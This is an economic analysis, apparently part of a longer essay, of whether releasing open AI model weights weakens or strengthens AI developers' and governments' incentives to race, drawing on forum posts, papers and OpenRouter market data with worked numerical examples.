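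The argument against the comparison is that a release takes only customers from the leader. A publication that blocks a patent removes a legal right the leader would otherwise have had, and competitors can then copy the invention. After a laggard releases weights, the leader is still the only firm that can sell its own model, though it has a cheaper competitor. The laggard could have had much the same effect on prices by offering its closed model for free, which nobody would call a defensive publication.

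But a free service can end, because the laggard might run out of money or start charging once the leader has left the market. Suppose that being the only seller of a certain level of capability is worth 10 a month for two years. If the leader expects the free service to last six months, it can still expect to earn 180 over the remaining 18 months. If the laggard instead releases weights under a permissive licence, other companies can keep hosting the model whatever happens to the laggard, so the leader can expect to earn almost nothing from that level of capability.

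This permanence is the best reason to compare a weights release with a defensive publication rather than a price cut. But it applies only to what the released model can do, so a leader that loses customers to the free model can win them back with a better one. Better research on the same invention would not recover a patent lost to a publication.

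## Does a free model weaken the leader's reason to build the next one?

A closed developer with a model on sale earns something even if it builds nothing new, so its incentive to build the next model is the extra profit it expects from doing so. A better free model lowers the price the developer can charge, but if this reduces its profit by the same amount whether or not it builds, its incentive to build is unchanged.

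### Lower revenue, same incentive

In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) makes a simple version of this argument, disputing the view that open models intensify the AI race and guessing that, if anything, they calm it.

One company sells a closed model to n identical customers for m days. A model that costs x to train is worth f(x) a day to each customer. If the best free model cost x and the company's own model cost a larger sum y, the company charges the value gap between the two:

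revenue = n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

Now suppose the company could build a model that costs z. The new model would bring in n × m × (f(z) − f(x)), and subtracting the revenue from the current model gives

upgrade incentive = n × m × (f(z) − f(y))

The free model's quality has dropped out of the formula. As long as the free model stays behind the current closed one, the company should build the new model if this sum is larger than the cost of training it.

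Take a current model worth 100 per customer-day and a next model worth 130.

| Value of the free model | Revenue from the current model | Revenue from the next model | Upgrade incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 110 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the free model improves from 60 to 90, the company loses three quarters of its current revenue, but its incentive to build the next model doesn't change. Above 100, the current model earns nothing, so further improvement in the free model reduces the next model's revenue and, with it, the incentive to build it.

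A free model can therefore weaken the incentive before it arrives, if the company expects it to be good enough. Let the free model be worth f(x) for the first k days and a higher value, f(x′), for the rest. If f(x′) lies between f(y) and f(z), then

upgrade incentive = n × k × (f(z) − f(y)) + n × (m − k) × (f(z) − f(x′))

Suppose the leader's current model is worth 100 a day to each customer, its next model would be worth 130, and the leader can charge the difference between its model's value and the free model's. If the free model stays at 60 for 100 days, upgrading at once adds 3,000 in revenue per customer. If the free model will reach 110 on day 50, the current model would earn nothing from then on and the next one would earn 20 a day, so upgrading adds 50 × 30 + 50 × 20 = 2,500. If the free model will reach only 95, the current model loses 1,750 of its revenue, but upgrading still adds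 3,000 because the next model would lose the same amount.

One commenter on the post thought that an approaching free release would instead make a company hurry to release its next model before customers leave. The formula has no such deadline. Having the new model a day sooner is worth 30 per customer before the free release and 20 after it. There is a deadline only if customers who leave are hard to win back. If half of them never return, a new model that is ready by day 50 earns 1,000 per original customer over the remaining 50 days, while one that is ready just after that earns about 500.

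In practice, customers leave gradually. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. Even there, buyers took about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment, so a leader that misses the date by a week or two would still have most of its customers.

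### When the free model does matter

The free model drops out because each extra unit of value gap adds the same amount to revenue. Profit may not work that way. Let P(g) be the leader's profit when the value gap is g, and let d be the amount the next model would add to the gap. Then

upgrade incentive = P(g + d) − P(g)

Shrinking the gap raises this number if profit is concave, meaning each extra unit of gap adds less profit than the one before. It lowers the number if profit is convex, meaning each extra unit adds more. The table applies three profit curves to the same models as before. The free model at 60 leaves the leader a gap of 40, and the free model at 90 leaves a gap of 10.

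| Profit curve | Upgrade incentive with the free model at 60 | Upgrade incentive with the free model at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: g | 30 | 30 |
| Concave: 10√g | 20.4 | 31.6 |
| Convex: g²/40 | 82.5 | 37.5 |

On the concave curve, the better free model increases the leader's incentive to upgrade by about 55 percent, though it halves the profit on the current model. On the convex curve, it reduces the incentive by more than half.

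Tight customer budgets would make the leader's profit concave in its gap over the free model. Suppose an upgrade widens that gap by 30 and no customer will spend more than 50 a day. A leader with a gap of 40 gains only 10 by upgrading, because it hits the spending limit, while a leader with a gap of 10 gains the full 30. A leader that is far ahead therefore has little reason to upgrade until a free model narrows the gap.

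The cost of running the models, which jessicata's model leaves out, can make the leader's profit convex in the gap between the closed model and the free one. If the closed model costs 20 a day more to serve, the leader earns nothing until the gap exceeds 20. An upgrade that widens the gap by 30 raises profit from 20 to 50 when the gap starts at 40. If a better free model has already narrowed the gap to 10, the same upgrade raises profit from nothing to 20, so the incentive to upgrade is a third smaller.

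Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that profit is convex in capability for most developers. They fitted a logit, a standard curve from economics in which a model's market share depends on its capability relative to the alternatives. They measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale, and a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold. On this curve, profit is convex for a firm with less than half the market. For example, a developer with 27 percent of the market gains 19 percentage points if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, rising to 46 percent, but loses only 13 points if it falls 0.3 behind, dropping to 14 percent.

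Between early 2024 and May 2026, the best open-weight model closed about half of its gap to the frontier, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an improvement of that size would raise the open-weight model's market share from 19 to 39 percent. Three equal closed developers would then have about 20 percent each, down from 27. By the same formula, a developer that then moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead would gain about 16 percentage points of the market, compared with 19 if the open-weight model had not improved. The better free model would therefore reduce each developer's market share by about a quarter, but its incentive to improve by only about an eighth.

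They also show that a rival's progress makes an incumbent's next improvement less valuable as long as the incumbent's share is below 68 percent. The largest share any model held was 47 percent.

The logit curve is S-shaped by construction, however, so the data show how steep it is but don't independently test whether profit follows that shape. OpenRouter's buyers also switch more readily than a bank with a tested system would. And the calculation holds prices fixed, whereas in jessicata's model the free model harms the leader only through the price. On this point the data support Zhang and colleagues, because closed developers mostly lost customers without changing their list prices, which moved in fewer than 5 percent of the months in which a model was on sale.

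### Slowing down or dropping out

A company that would gain a lot from upgrading if it stayed in business can still do better by quitting. That gain determines how fast it upgrades, but whether it stays depends on its total profit after fixed costs.

The earlier example, with linear profit and 100 days, shows the difference. Keeping the company running costs 2,500 per customer, and training the next model costs another 2,000.

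| | Free model at 60 | Free model at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| Build the next model | 2,500 | −500 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, building leaves the company 1,000 better off than standing still. But when the free model is worth 90, the company loses money either way and should quit. A better free model doesn't slow the company at all until its value passes 85, and then the company stops altogether. A leader that is still building quickly may therefore be close to giving up, so its pace doesn't show that free models have no effect on it. A company can also keep going past the point where it loses money, for as long as investors expect later models to pay.

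Another commenter described a laboratory that wants to survive but would rather not push AI forward as fast as it can. A steadily improving free model would first speed this laboratory up and then put it out of business. Suppose the laboratory needs 30 per customer-day to cover its costs. With the free model at 60, its current model brings in 40, so it can hold back. With the free model at 90, the current model brings in only 10, so it has to build the next one, which brings in 40. With the free model at 110, even the next model brings in only 20, and the laboratory fails.

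*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) cites a similar account of ordinary firms, a 1983 model by Hart in which managers care mostly about keeping the firm afloat, so stiffer competition makes them work harder. The paper notes that this effect disappears if the managers value money enough. The cautious laboratory is likewise an exception to the profit calculation, and how much it matters depends on whether any leading developer behaves that way.

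Fixed costs can also slow a company that stays in the market. Zhang and colleagues simulate two developers that decide each month whether to pay for a new release. If a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer makes four a year. If it costs 4 percent, each makes one and a half. Free models that took revenue out of the paid market would push developers towards the slower pace, because the same release would cost a larger share of the remaining revenue. But paid revenue would have to fall by 85 percent to raise that share from 0.6 to 4 percent.

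### What the leader already has to lose

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. In the example with the free model at 60, the next model would earn 70 per customer-day, but 40 of that would only replace what the current model earns.

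A free model reduces the current profit that discourages the leader from building its next model, but it reduces the next model's profit by the same amount. With the free model at 90, the leader earns only 10 now and would earn only 40 from the next model, so its gain from building is still 30.

Arrow's result is also limited to inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. *Product Innovation Incentives* instead considers a new product that competes with an old one, and compares a monopolist that sells the old product with a firm whose rival sells it. The monopolist can have the stronger incentive to develop the new product, but only if the new product is better, as a next-generation AI model normally would be.

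Arrow's monopolist was secure as well, in the sense that nobody else would make the invention if it didn't. The leader in jessicata's model is secure too, since there is only one closed developer. A real leader that waits may find that a rival has built the 130 model first, which would leave its own model worth nothing to customers who can buy the better one. Let q be the chance of that happening if the leader waits, and assume that building first keeps the rival out. Per customer-day,

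upgrade incentive = (f(z) − f(y)) + q × (f(y) − f(x))

The free model affects the incentive again, because the leader now builds partly to protect its current profit, and a better free model reduces that profit. If q is one half, raising the free model from 60 to 90 cuts the incentive from 50 to 35. If the leader is certain that a rival will overtake it, the same change cuts the incentive from 70 to 40. A free model therefore discourages a leader in a close race more than it would a secure monopolist. The prize shrinks as it does in the patent models, but because of customers' choices rather than the patent office's decisions.

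Closely matched developers may respond in the opposite way. Aghion and colleagues model industries with two firms, either level or one step apart. Level firms make some profit if they avoid undercutting each other. Tougher competition takes that profit away but leaves the reward for getting a step ahead, so both firms do more research to escape the competition (the "escape-competition effect"). A firm that is behind does less research, because catching up would only bring it level, where it would no longer make that profit.

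By their formulas, going from full collusion to full competition raises the research rate of level firms by about 47 percent and lowers the laggard's by about 25 percent. This assumes that each step doubles productivity and that the laggard has a small chance of catching up by copying (a rate of 0.1).

A free model could have the same effect on two closed developers that both sell models worth 100. Suppose they split the customers evenly and each charges 20, so each earns an average of 10 per customer across the whole market. The first to build a model worth 130 can charge every customer 30, its advantage over the other closed model, and so gains 20. A free model worth 90 would force the price of the 100 models down to 10, leaving each developer earning 5. The first to reach 130 could still charge 30, because the other closed model would still be the next best choice, so it would now gain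 25. A third developer still trying to reach 100 would have less reason to continue.

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The peak was close to the median industry, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales. Because innovation can itself change competition, they also used privatisations, the European single market and British competition rulings as outside shocks, and the pattern held. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes a looser historical claim about software, that open alternatives constantly pushed closed developers to innovate.

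None of this settles how a developer with a clear lead would respond. Aghion and colleagues assume that when such a leader takes another step, the laggard automatically copies the previous one. The lead can never grow, so the leader in their model does no research. That assumption made the mathematics manageable, but it rules out the decision a frontier developer faces.

### When the prize isn't worth winning

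The analysis so far assumes that the developer compares only profits and costs. Some economists also include the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which changes the effect of a smaller prize.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. They also find a critical market size, which an account by the first two authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), describes as a number of firms. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

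Firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. A crude calculation shows how this works. The winner gets 100, each firm spends 15, and there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that costs every firm 200, an expected loss of 30. With two evenly matched firms, each expects 50 − 15 − 30 = 5. With three, each expects to lose about 12. But a firm that stays out while the others race expects to lose 30, so all three take part.

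If a free model cuts the prize to 60, each of the three firms expects to lose 25, but all three still prefer to race. If the prize falls to 40, a firm's one in three chance of winning is worth about 13, less than the 15 it spends, so one firm drops out. The other two carry on because each now has a half chance of winning, which is worth 20. In this example, a smaller prize lowers every firm's expected return well before it makes any firm stop, and the race slows only when fewer firms are in it.

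Lost revenue could also leave each firm with less to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms with fewer resources always take longer to reach AGI, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. A free model that reduced the revenue of a small group of leaders might therefore make the race slower but more dangerous.

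*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by another route. In its model, firms deploy as fast as they can even when they expect to be worse off for it, and they do so in more circumstances when the risk of catastrophe is higher. That result depends on a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later. A free model released soon after the winner's would weaken that condition, unless the winner already had an irreversible lead.

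Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the prize. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outdoes human scientists in every field. A laboratory that speeds up arrives sooner and has a better chance of winning commercial leadership, but it also adds to a danger that all the laboratories share. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

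hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. The contest for the prize accounts for all but 0.75 percentage points of that. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 if a common rule set everyone's pace.

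Halving κ lengthens the race to about 29 months. Halving π would do the same, because the formula uses only their product. To halve π, a free model would have to cut the prize by two thirds and leave the rest of each laboratory's value unchanged. If it reduced the prize and the rest of that value by the same proportion, neither π nor the pace would change. Laboratories in Gan's model have no running costs, so none drops out, but Gan also calculates that a race between two laboratories would take about 28 months instead of 18.

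These results come from a scenario in which Gan chose κ so that the race would last 18 months and took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published forecast.

Gan also finds that open source, in an ideal form, would slow the laboratories to the 69-month pace. Every laboratory would publish its findings immediately, so none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research because that research would move everyone forward. But this requires every laboratory, including the leader, to publish its findings and not just its weights. If only a laggard releases a model, the leader's research stays private and the race continues. Gan lists delayed releases, private research and foreign rivals as ways reality differs from the ideal.

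### Founders, prestige and governments

Several of jessicata's readers objected that the people who decide whether to race don't calculate profits this way. One said that people who manage to start companies mostly have great faith in their own success. Poor prospects would take a long time to discourage them, and in the meantime a free model would push them to stay ahead.

In the example with fixed costs, the company should quit once the free model is worth more than 85. A founder who believes that customers will value the next model at 160 instead of 130 won't quit until the free model reaches 115. At that point the company loses 3,000 per customer over 100 days. This optimism matters most when investors share it. The founder also overestimates the incentive to upgrade, at 60 a day instead of 30, but would do so even without a free model.

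Prestige can set off a race among developers that give their models away. A reader gave the example of two such developers, Alice and Bob. Alice would like AI to progress more slowly, but she also wants to have the best open model. When Bob releases a better one, she brings forward her own next release. Only one developer can have the best open model, so a small improvement by Bob takes all the prestige from her, and she can win it back with a small improvement of her own. The race would also affect closed developers, because each new release raises the value of the free model they have to beat.

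The effect on governments is less clear. One commenter thought that free models probably reduce the commercial incentive to race but could increase the strategic incentive. A government that had decided it couldn't catch up might start spending heavily once its researchers could learn from a nearly state-of-the-art model. A company in the same position would also face a less profitable market, but lower profits would matter little to a government.

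The same commenter suggested that a government might see the race as a contest to gain a lead large enough to win any military or economic competition. The value gap between its model and the free one can serve as a proxy for that lead. If the necessary lead is 50, a country whose current model is worth 100 can reach it by building the 130 model when the free one is worth 60, but not when the free one is worth 90. In the second case the upgrade is pointless, and the government must either attempt something much bigger or give up. If the necessary lead is only 35, the country already has it when the free model is worth 60, loses it when the free model reaches 90, and can regain it by building the 130 model. The same release therefore discourages one government and spurs on another, depending on how large a lead each needs, which neither can know in advance.

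Governments may care more about a shrinking prize than the objection assumes. A forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that if a country can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing is less disastrous, so both sides have less reason to race. A country that could download a model nearly as good would be in much the same position, as long as the winner couldn't do anything decisive in the months before the free model caught up. The case that free models draw governments into the race therefore depends mainly on how much a downloaded model helps their researchers build a better one.

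## Does releasing weights help rivals enter or speed up?

A released model saves whoever downloads it some of the work of building a better one. It also lowers what customers will pay for the better one, so a release can make entering the market both cheaper and less profitable.

### What a rival gets from the download

The clearest figures on the saving come from Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its programming. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that about a quarter of the computation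 behind the finished model came from Kimi. By that figure, Cursor would have needed about a third more computation than it used if it had trained an equivalent starting model itself.

Cursor used the same Kimi weights for Composer 2.5 in May. The newsletter post *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of the computation at 85 percent this time. The computation behind the Kimi weights hadn't changed, so Cursor must have nearly doubled its own. The new model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

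These shares probably understate the saving, because they leave out the failed experiments, data collection and staff time that went into Kimi. But the share that a given free model saves shrinks as a company plans larger training runs. According to *Composer 2.5* (2026), Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation. If that means ten times as much as Composer 2.5, all the computation that went into Kimi K2.5 would equal about 1.5 percent of the new model's total.

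Open weights also let companies test training methods cheaply on a small model before paying for a large run. Cursor tried its training recipe on a much smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, at three levels of computation. It found that more extra training on code led to better results from reinforcement learning afterwards.

A developer can also use a released model to produce training data. DeepSeek made the six smaller models it released with R1 by training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A rival that runs a released model on its own chips can do the same, and nobody can cut it off. Rivals can also collect answers from a closed model, but its owner can forbid this, limit the number of requests or close their accounts.

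Finally, a release proves that something can be done. Suppose a developer thinks an approach has a 40 percent chance of working. It won't spend 50 to pursue a prize of 100, but it will once it knows the approach works. A rumour may be enough. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing that outsiders had made a breakthrough. A closed model on sale also proves that something can be done, so this kind of help isn't specific to open weights.

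### Cheaper entry into a poorer market

Suppose a new company could build a closed model worth 110 a day to each customer. The best free model is worth 60 a day, so the company could charge 50 a day, or 5,000 over 100 days. Training from scratch costs 4,000 per customer. Then another developer releases weights that would save the new company a quarter of that cost.

The outcome depends on how well the released model serves the newcomer's customers without further training. The release might raise the value of the free alternative from 60 to 90 if the newcomer sells a general-purpose model, but only to 65 if the newcomer sells a specialised coding tool.

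| | No release | Release, general-purpose newcomer | Release, coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Training cost | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Payoff | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,500 |

The general-purpose newcomer stays out, even though entry has become cheaper. The release would have to cut its training cost by three quarters to leave it as well off as before. The specialist gains, and would still gain as long as the release improved its customers' free alternative by less than 10 a day. Cursor resembles the specialist because it sells its model as part of an editor and trains it for that editor.

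Budgets also limit entry. A general-purpose newcomer that could raise only 3,200 per customer could not afford to train a model from scratch, however profitable the market was. After the release it can afford to enter, but it has little reason to unless it expects to earn money from something other than the model.

A company that expects a release may also delay its own work. In the example, the specialist loses 50 in revenue for each day it waits and saves 1,000 by starting from the released model, so it should wait for any release less than 20 days away. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may similarly delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. They also find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike, as they would be if many firms built on the same weights.

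A laggard's release gives the leader little of this help, because the leader already has a better model to start from. The leader might still learn something from an unusual design or from a method described in the accompanying report. The release helps firms behind the laggard most, and they may soon become the laggard's closest competitors.

### What the releaser gets back

Moonshot seemed pleased with Cursor's work. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through a hosting service under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot also got publicity and could read Cursor's published account of how to improve its model.

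Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, weigh gains like these against the help a release gives to rivals. Each developer has a position, a number that represents its scientific progress, including the research it will do on its own. If it releases its model, it moves forward by δ, because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements and because a better reputation attracts recruits. Each rival moves forward by its own amount, Δ. The race is winner-takes-all, so a developer cares only about its distance from the best of the others:

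payoff = own position − best rival's position

A developer should therefore release if δ is larger than the amount by which the release advances its best rival. For example, suppose the leader is at 10 and the laggard is at 7.

| | Laggard's position | Leader's position | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Release with δ = 1 and Δ = 0.4 | 8 | 10.4 | −2.4 |
| Release with δ = 0 and Δ = 0.4 | 7 | 10.4 | −3.4 |

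Mladenovic and colleagues expect developers that are far behind to have the most reason to release weights. These developers can still benefit from outside help and have little to teach the leader, so δ is likely to exceed Δ. A strong developer with a close rival has less reason to release, though it can ignore any help the release gives to firms too far behind to become its best rival.

They also allow partial release, and give open weights as an example. Suppose there is a third developer at 9.8, and a full release by the laggard would advance the laggard by 0.6, the leader by 0.4 and the third developer by 1. At first, releasing helps the laggard gain on the leader. But once the laggard has released one-third of what it could, the third developer catches up with the leader, and any further release helps the third developer more than the laggard. The laggard's payoff is −3 if it releases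 nothing, about −2.93 if it stops at one-third, and −3.2 if it releases everything.

In this version, every part of a release helps the releaser and its rivals in the same proportion, which probably isn't true of real releases. Publishing weights without the training method may bring in users and bug reports while other developers learn fairly little. A developer can therefore try to release the parts that help it a lot (high δ) and help its rivals little (low Δ).

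In this model, a developer can't gain from a release by hurting the leader, because a release never moves the leader backwards. Each developer's own research is a fixed part of its position, so a release can't lead anyone to spend less. A negative Δ could represent a leader that loses revenue and cuts its research. With δ at 0 and Δ at −0.5, release would improve the laggard's payoff from −3 to −2.5. But that would assume the deterrent effect instead of explaining it, and Mladenovic and colleagues treat Δ as a gain throughout.

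Their model is therefore better at explaining why a laggard might release for its own benefit than at predicting the speed of the race. It does imply that a release adds to the total progress of all developers, by 1.4 in the second row of the table. A developer with a δ of 0.3 and a Δ of 0.4 would add 0.7 to the total by releasing, but would keep its model closed. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act reduces compliance costs for some open releases regardless of the developer's position in the race. An exemption worth slightly more than 0.1 would lead the developer in this example to release, while a developer with a δ of 1 would have released anyway.

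### When news of progress speeds up a rival

A release can also change what rivals believe. In the patent models, a leader sometimes reveals its progress to get a laggard to give up. Ding examines the opposite reaction, in which a laboratory publicly warns of a dangerous capability and a rival speeds up because the warning suggests the laboratory is ahead.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders could start patching, but competitors also learned what Anthropic had built. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving selected security users access to its models. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the disclosure affected OpenAI's release schedule.

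In Ding's model, laboratory A finds proof that its system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. A may also have reached a milestone that puts it ahead, but outsiders can't see whether it has. Laboratory B then decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. The warning proves only the danger, but advanced projects turn up dangerous results more often than others, so B has reason to think A has reached the milestone.

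In the numerical illustration, B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, or by 6 if the danger is real. Before any warning, B puts the chance that A is advanced at 22 percent and the chance of danger at 20 percent, so it would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating. If an inspector picked projects at random and published any proof of danger, such a report would raise B's estimate of the chance that A is advanced to 70 percent. B would then accelerate even though it had learned that the danger was real, because it would expect to gain 7 − 6 = 1.

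B accelerates here because it can still catch up. Ding notes that the effect reverses if A's lead is insurmountable. Suppose accelerating is worth 0 to B if A is advanced and 6 if A isn't. Without news, B expects to gain about 1.1 from accelerating, so it speeds up. After the same report, it expects to lose 4.2, so it keeps to its planned pace. A little more than half of this drop comes from the news about A's progress, and the rest from the danger.

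B also learns less about A's progress from a warning than from a random inspection, because A chooses whether to publish. B's acceleration lowers A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced but by only 1 if it isn't, so A stays silent more often when it is advanced. B allows for this and accelerates after only some warnings. The table shows what happens when an outside reward raises A's payoff from publishing a warning.

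| | Warning worth 4 to A | Warning worth 7 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn, if they find a danger | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that warn, if they find a danger | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

Each warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but each time B speeds up in response, the chance rises by 4 points. Warnings therefore increase the overall risk if B speeds up after more than three quarters of them. If A gets no outside reward, its warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because A shares in the damage from an accident and would stay silent if warning made one more likely.

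If A releases its weights, B can download and test the model instead of inferring A's progress from a warning, so it has much less to guess. With Ding's original numbers and no known danger, B gains 7 by accelerating if A is an advanced laboratory and loses 3 if it isn't. A release that showed which kind of laboratory A was would therefore make B always accelerate against an advanced one and never against any other.

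The test still gives only a minimum for A's progress, since A may have a better model that it hasn't released. Unlike Ding's warning, a release also gives B technical help, which makes acceleration cheaper, and gives B's customers a free alternative, which makes catching up less valuable. If the free model cut the value of catching up from 10 to less than 3, B wouldn't accelerate even if it knew that A was advanced. This loss of value makes a release less likely than a warning to prompt B to accelerate, but only where B is racing for customers that the free model can serve.

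Ding also considers a confidential warning that reaches fewer defenders and that B never sees. When a public warning is worth 4 to A, adding this option cuts the chance that B accelerates after a public warning from 61 percent to about 8 percent. Advanced laboratories can now report confidentially, so they go public only if B is unlikely to respond. A developer has a similar choice between giving a model to selected security researchers and giving it to everyone.

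### Openness and safety in the early theory

Economists and philosophers were debating whether openness makes an AI race more dangerous years before developers released large language models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, model teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

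score = capability − safety

builds the first powerful AI. Its level of safety is also the chance that the project succeeds. Otherwise there is a disaster that harms everyone.

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind risks losing the race if it is careful.

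When every team's capability is public, the chance of disaster depends heavily on how far ahead the leading team is. If it leads by 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If a release by someone else helps the second team narrow the gap to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 percent. Releasing weights therefore carries two risks in this model, because it reveals capability and can narrow the gap.

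The result about information is less general than it looks. With less hostile teams and a smaller range of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing everything can be safer than knowing only one's own position. They also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that rises with a team's lead:

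chance of winning = e^(m × own score) ÷ (e^(m × own score) + e^(m × rival's score))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99 percent chance if m is 10. Public information leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, and to cut their precautions if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

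Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find a benefit from transparency. They model two firms that can either race or hold themselves to a safer pace. If a firm's capabilities outpace safety research, both firms are exposed to a common disaster. Holding back is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a time before deployment, because a firm can't tell whether its rival is holding back too. An open release does little to solve this, because it reveals a model the developer has chosen to deploy while work in progress stays hidden.

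Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers speed as well as safety. Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which goes well beyond publishing weights. This openness spreads existing techniques in the short term. In the longer term, it may also weaken the incentive to invest in research, because firms can't keep as much of the profit from their ideas.

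Firms still have some incentives to do original research under openness. A firm may do it so that its staff can understand and use other people's research, and the originator of an idea has a head start while others copy it. Bostrom therefore thinks that requiring every developer to be more open could speed up or slow down progress, but that one developer choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up.

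Bostrom argues that the case for openness speeding up progress is strongest for theory and better research methods, and weaker for products that compete directly with commercial ones. A finished AI model is such a product. Bostrom cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which free innovation from philanthropists can slow growth by crowding out too much commercial research. This happens only under some assumptions, but the situation is closer to releasing a strong free AI model than to publishing an algorithm.

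Bostrom's larger worry is a close race. If developers share the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in data and computing power, so more of them can stay near the frontier. A leader that needed six months to finish work on controlling its system might then have to skip that work or lose its lead. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so if a leader stopped for six months today, an open model could roughly catch up. Many rivals could then use it, including some less willing to stop. But Bostrom was writing about the last stage before superintelligence, and a lead in current models may be a poor guide to who will be ahead then.

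### Governments that enter for security

A government may build its own model even if it could never sell it, because it fears what another country would do with a better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this with a number for enmity, η. A country gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − η if its rival does. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, entering the race is worthwhile if

chance of winning × η > cost of entering

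Suppose entering costs 0.1, η is 0.8 and a country has a 10 percent chance of winning. Entry is worth 0.08, so the country stays out. If open weights raise its chance to 20 percent, entry is worth 0.16 and it joins the race. But open weights may also make losing less serious, as stolen weights would. If that lowers η below 0.5, the country still stays out.

The second effect may be stronger for middle-sized countries. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that countries outside the contest for global dominance can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing a frontier model. These countries depend on open models continuing to catch up with frontier models within months. If those releases stopped, some of these governments might decide they needed a model of their own.

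The largest powers are less likely to settle for a model that everyone has. They can also make better use of it, because computing power matters more once algorithms are shared. Bostrom notes that computing power is easier for governments to control than a scientific breakthrough. But the advantage would shift towards small groups if the last step to a much more powerful system were a single idea that anyone with the shared code could add.

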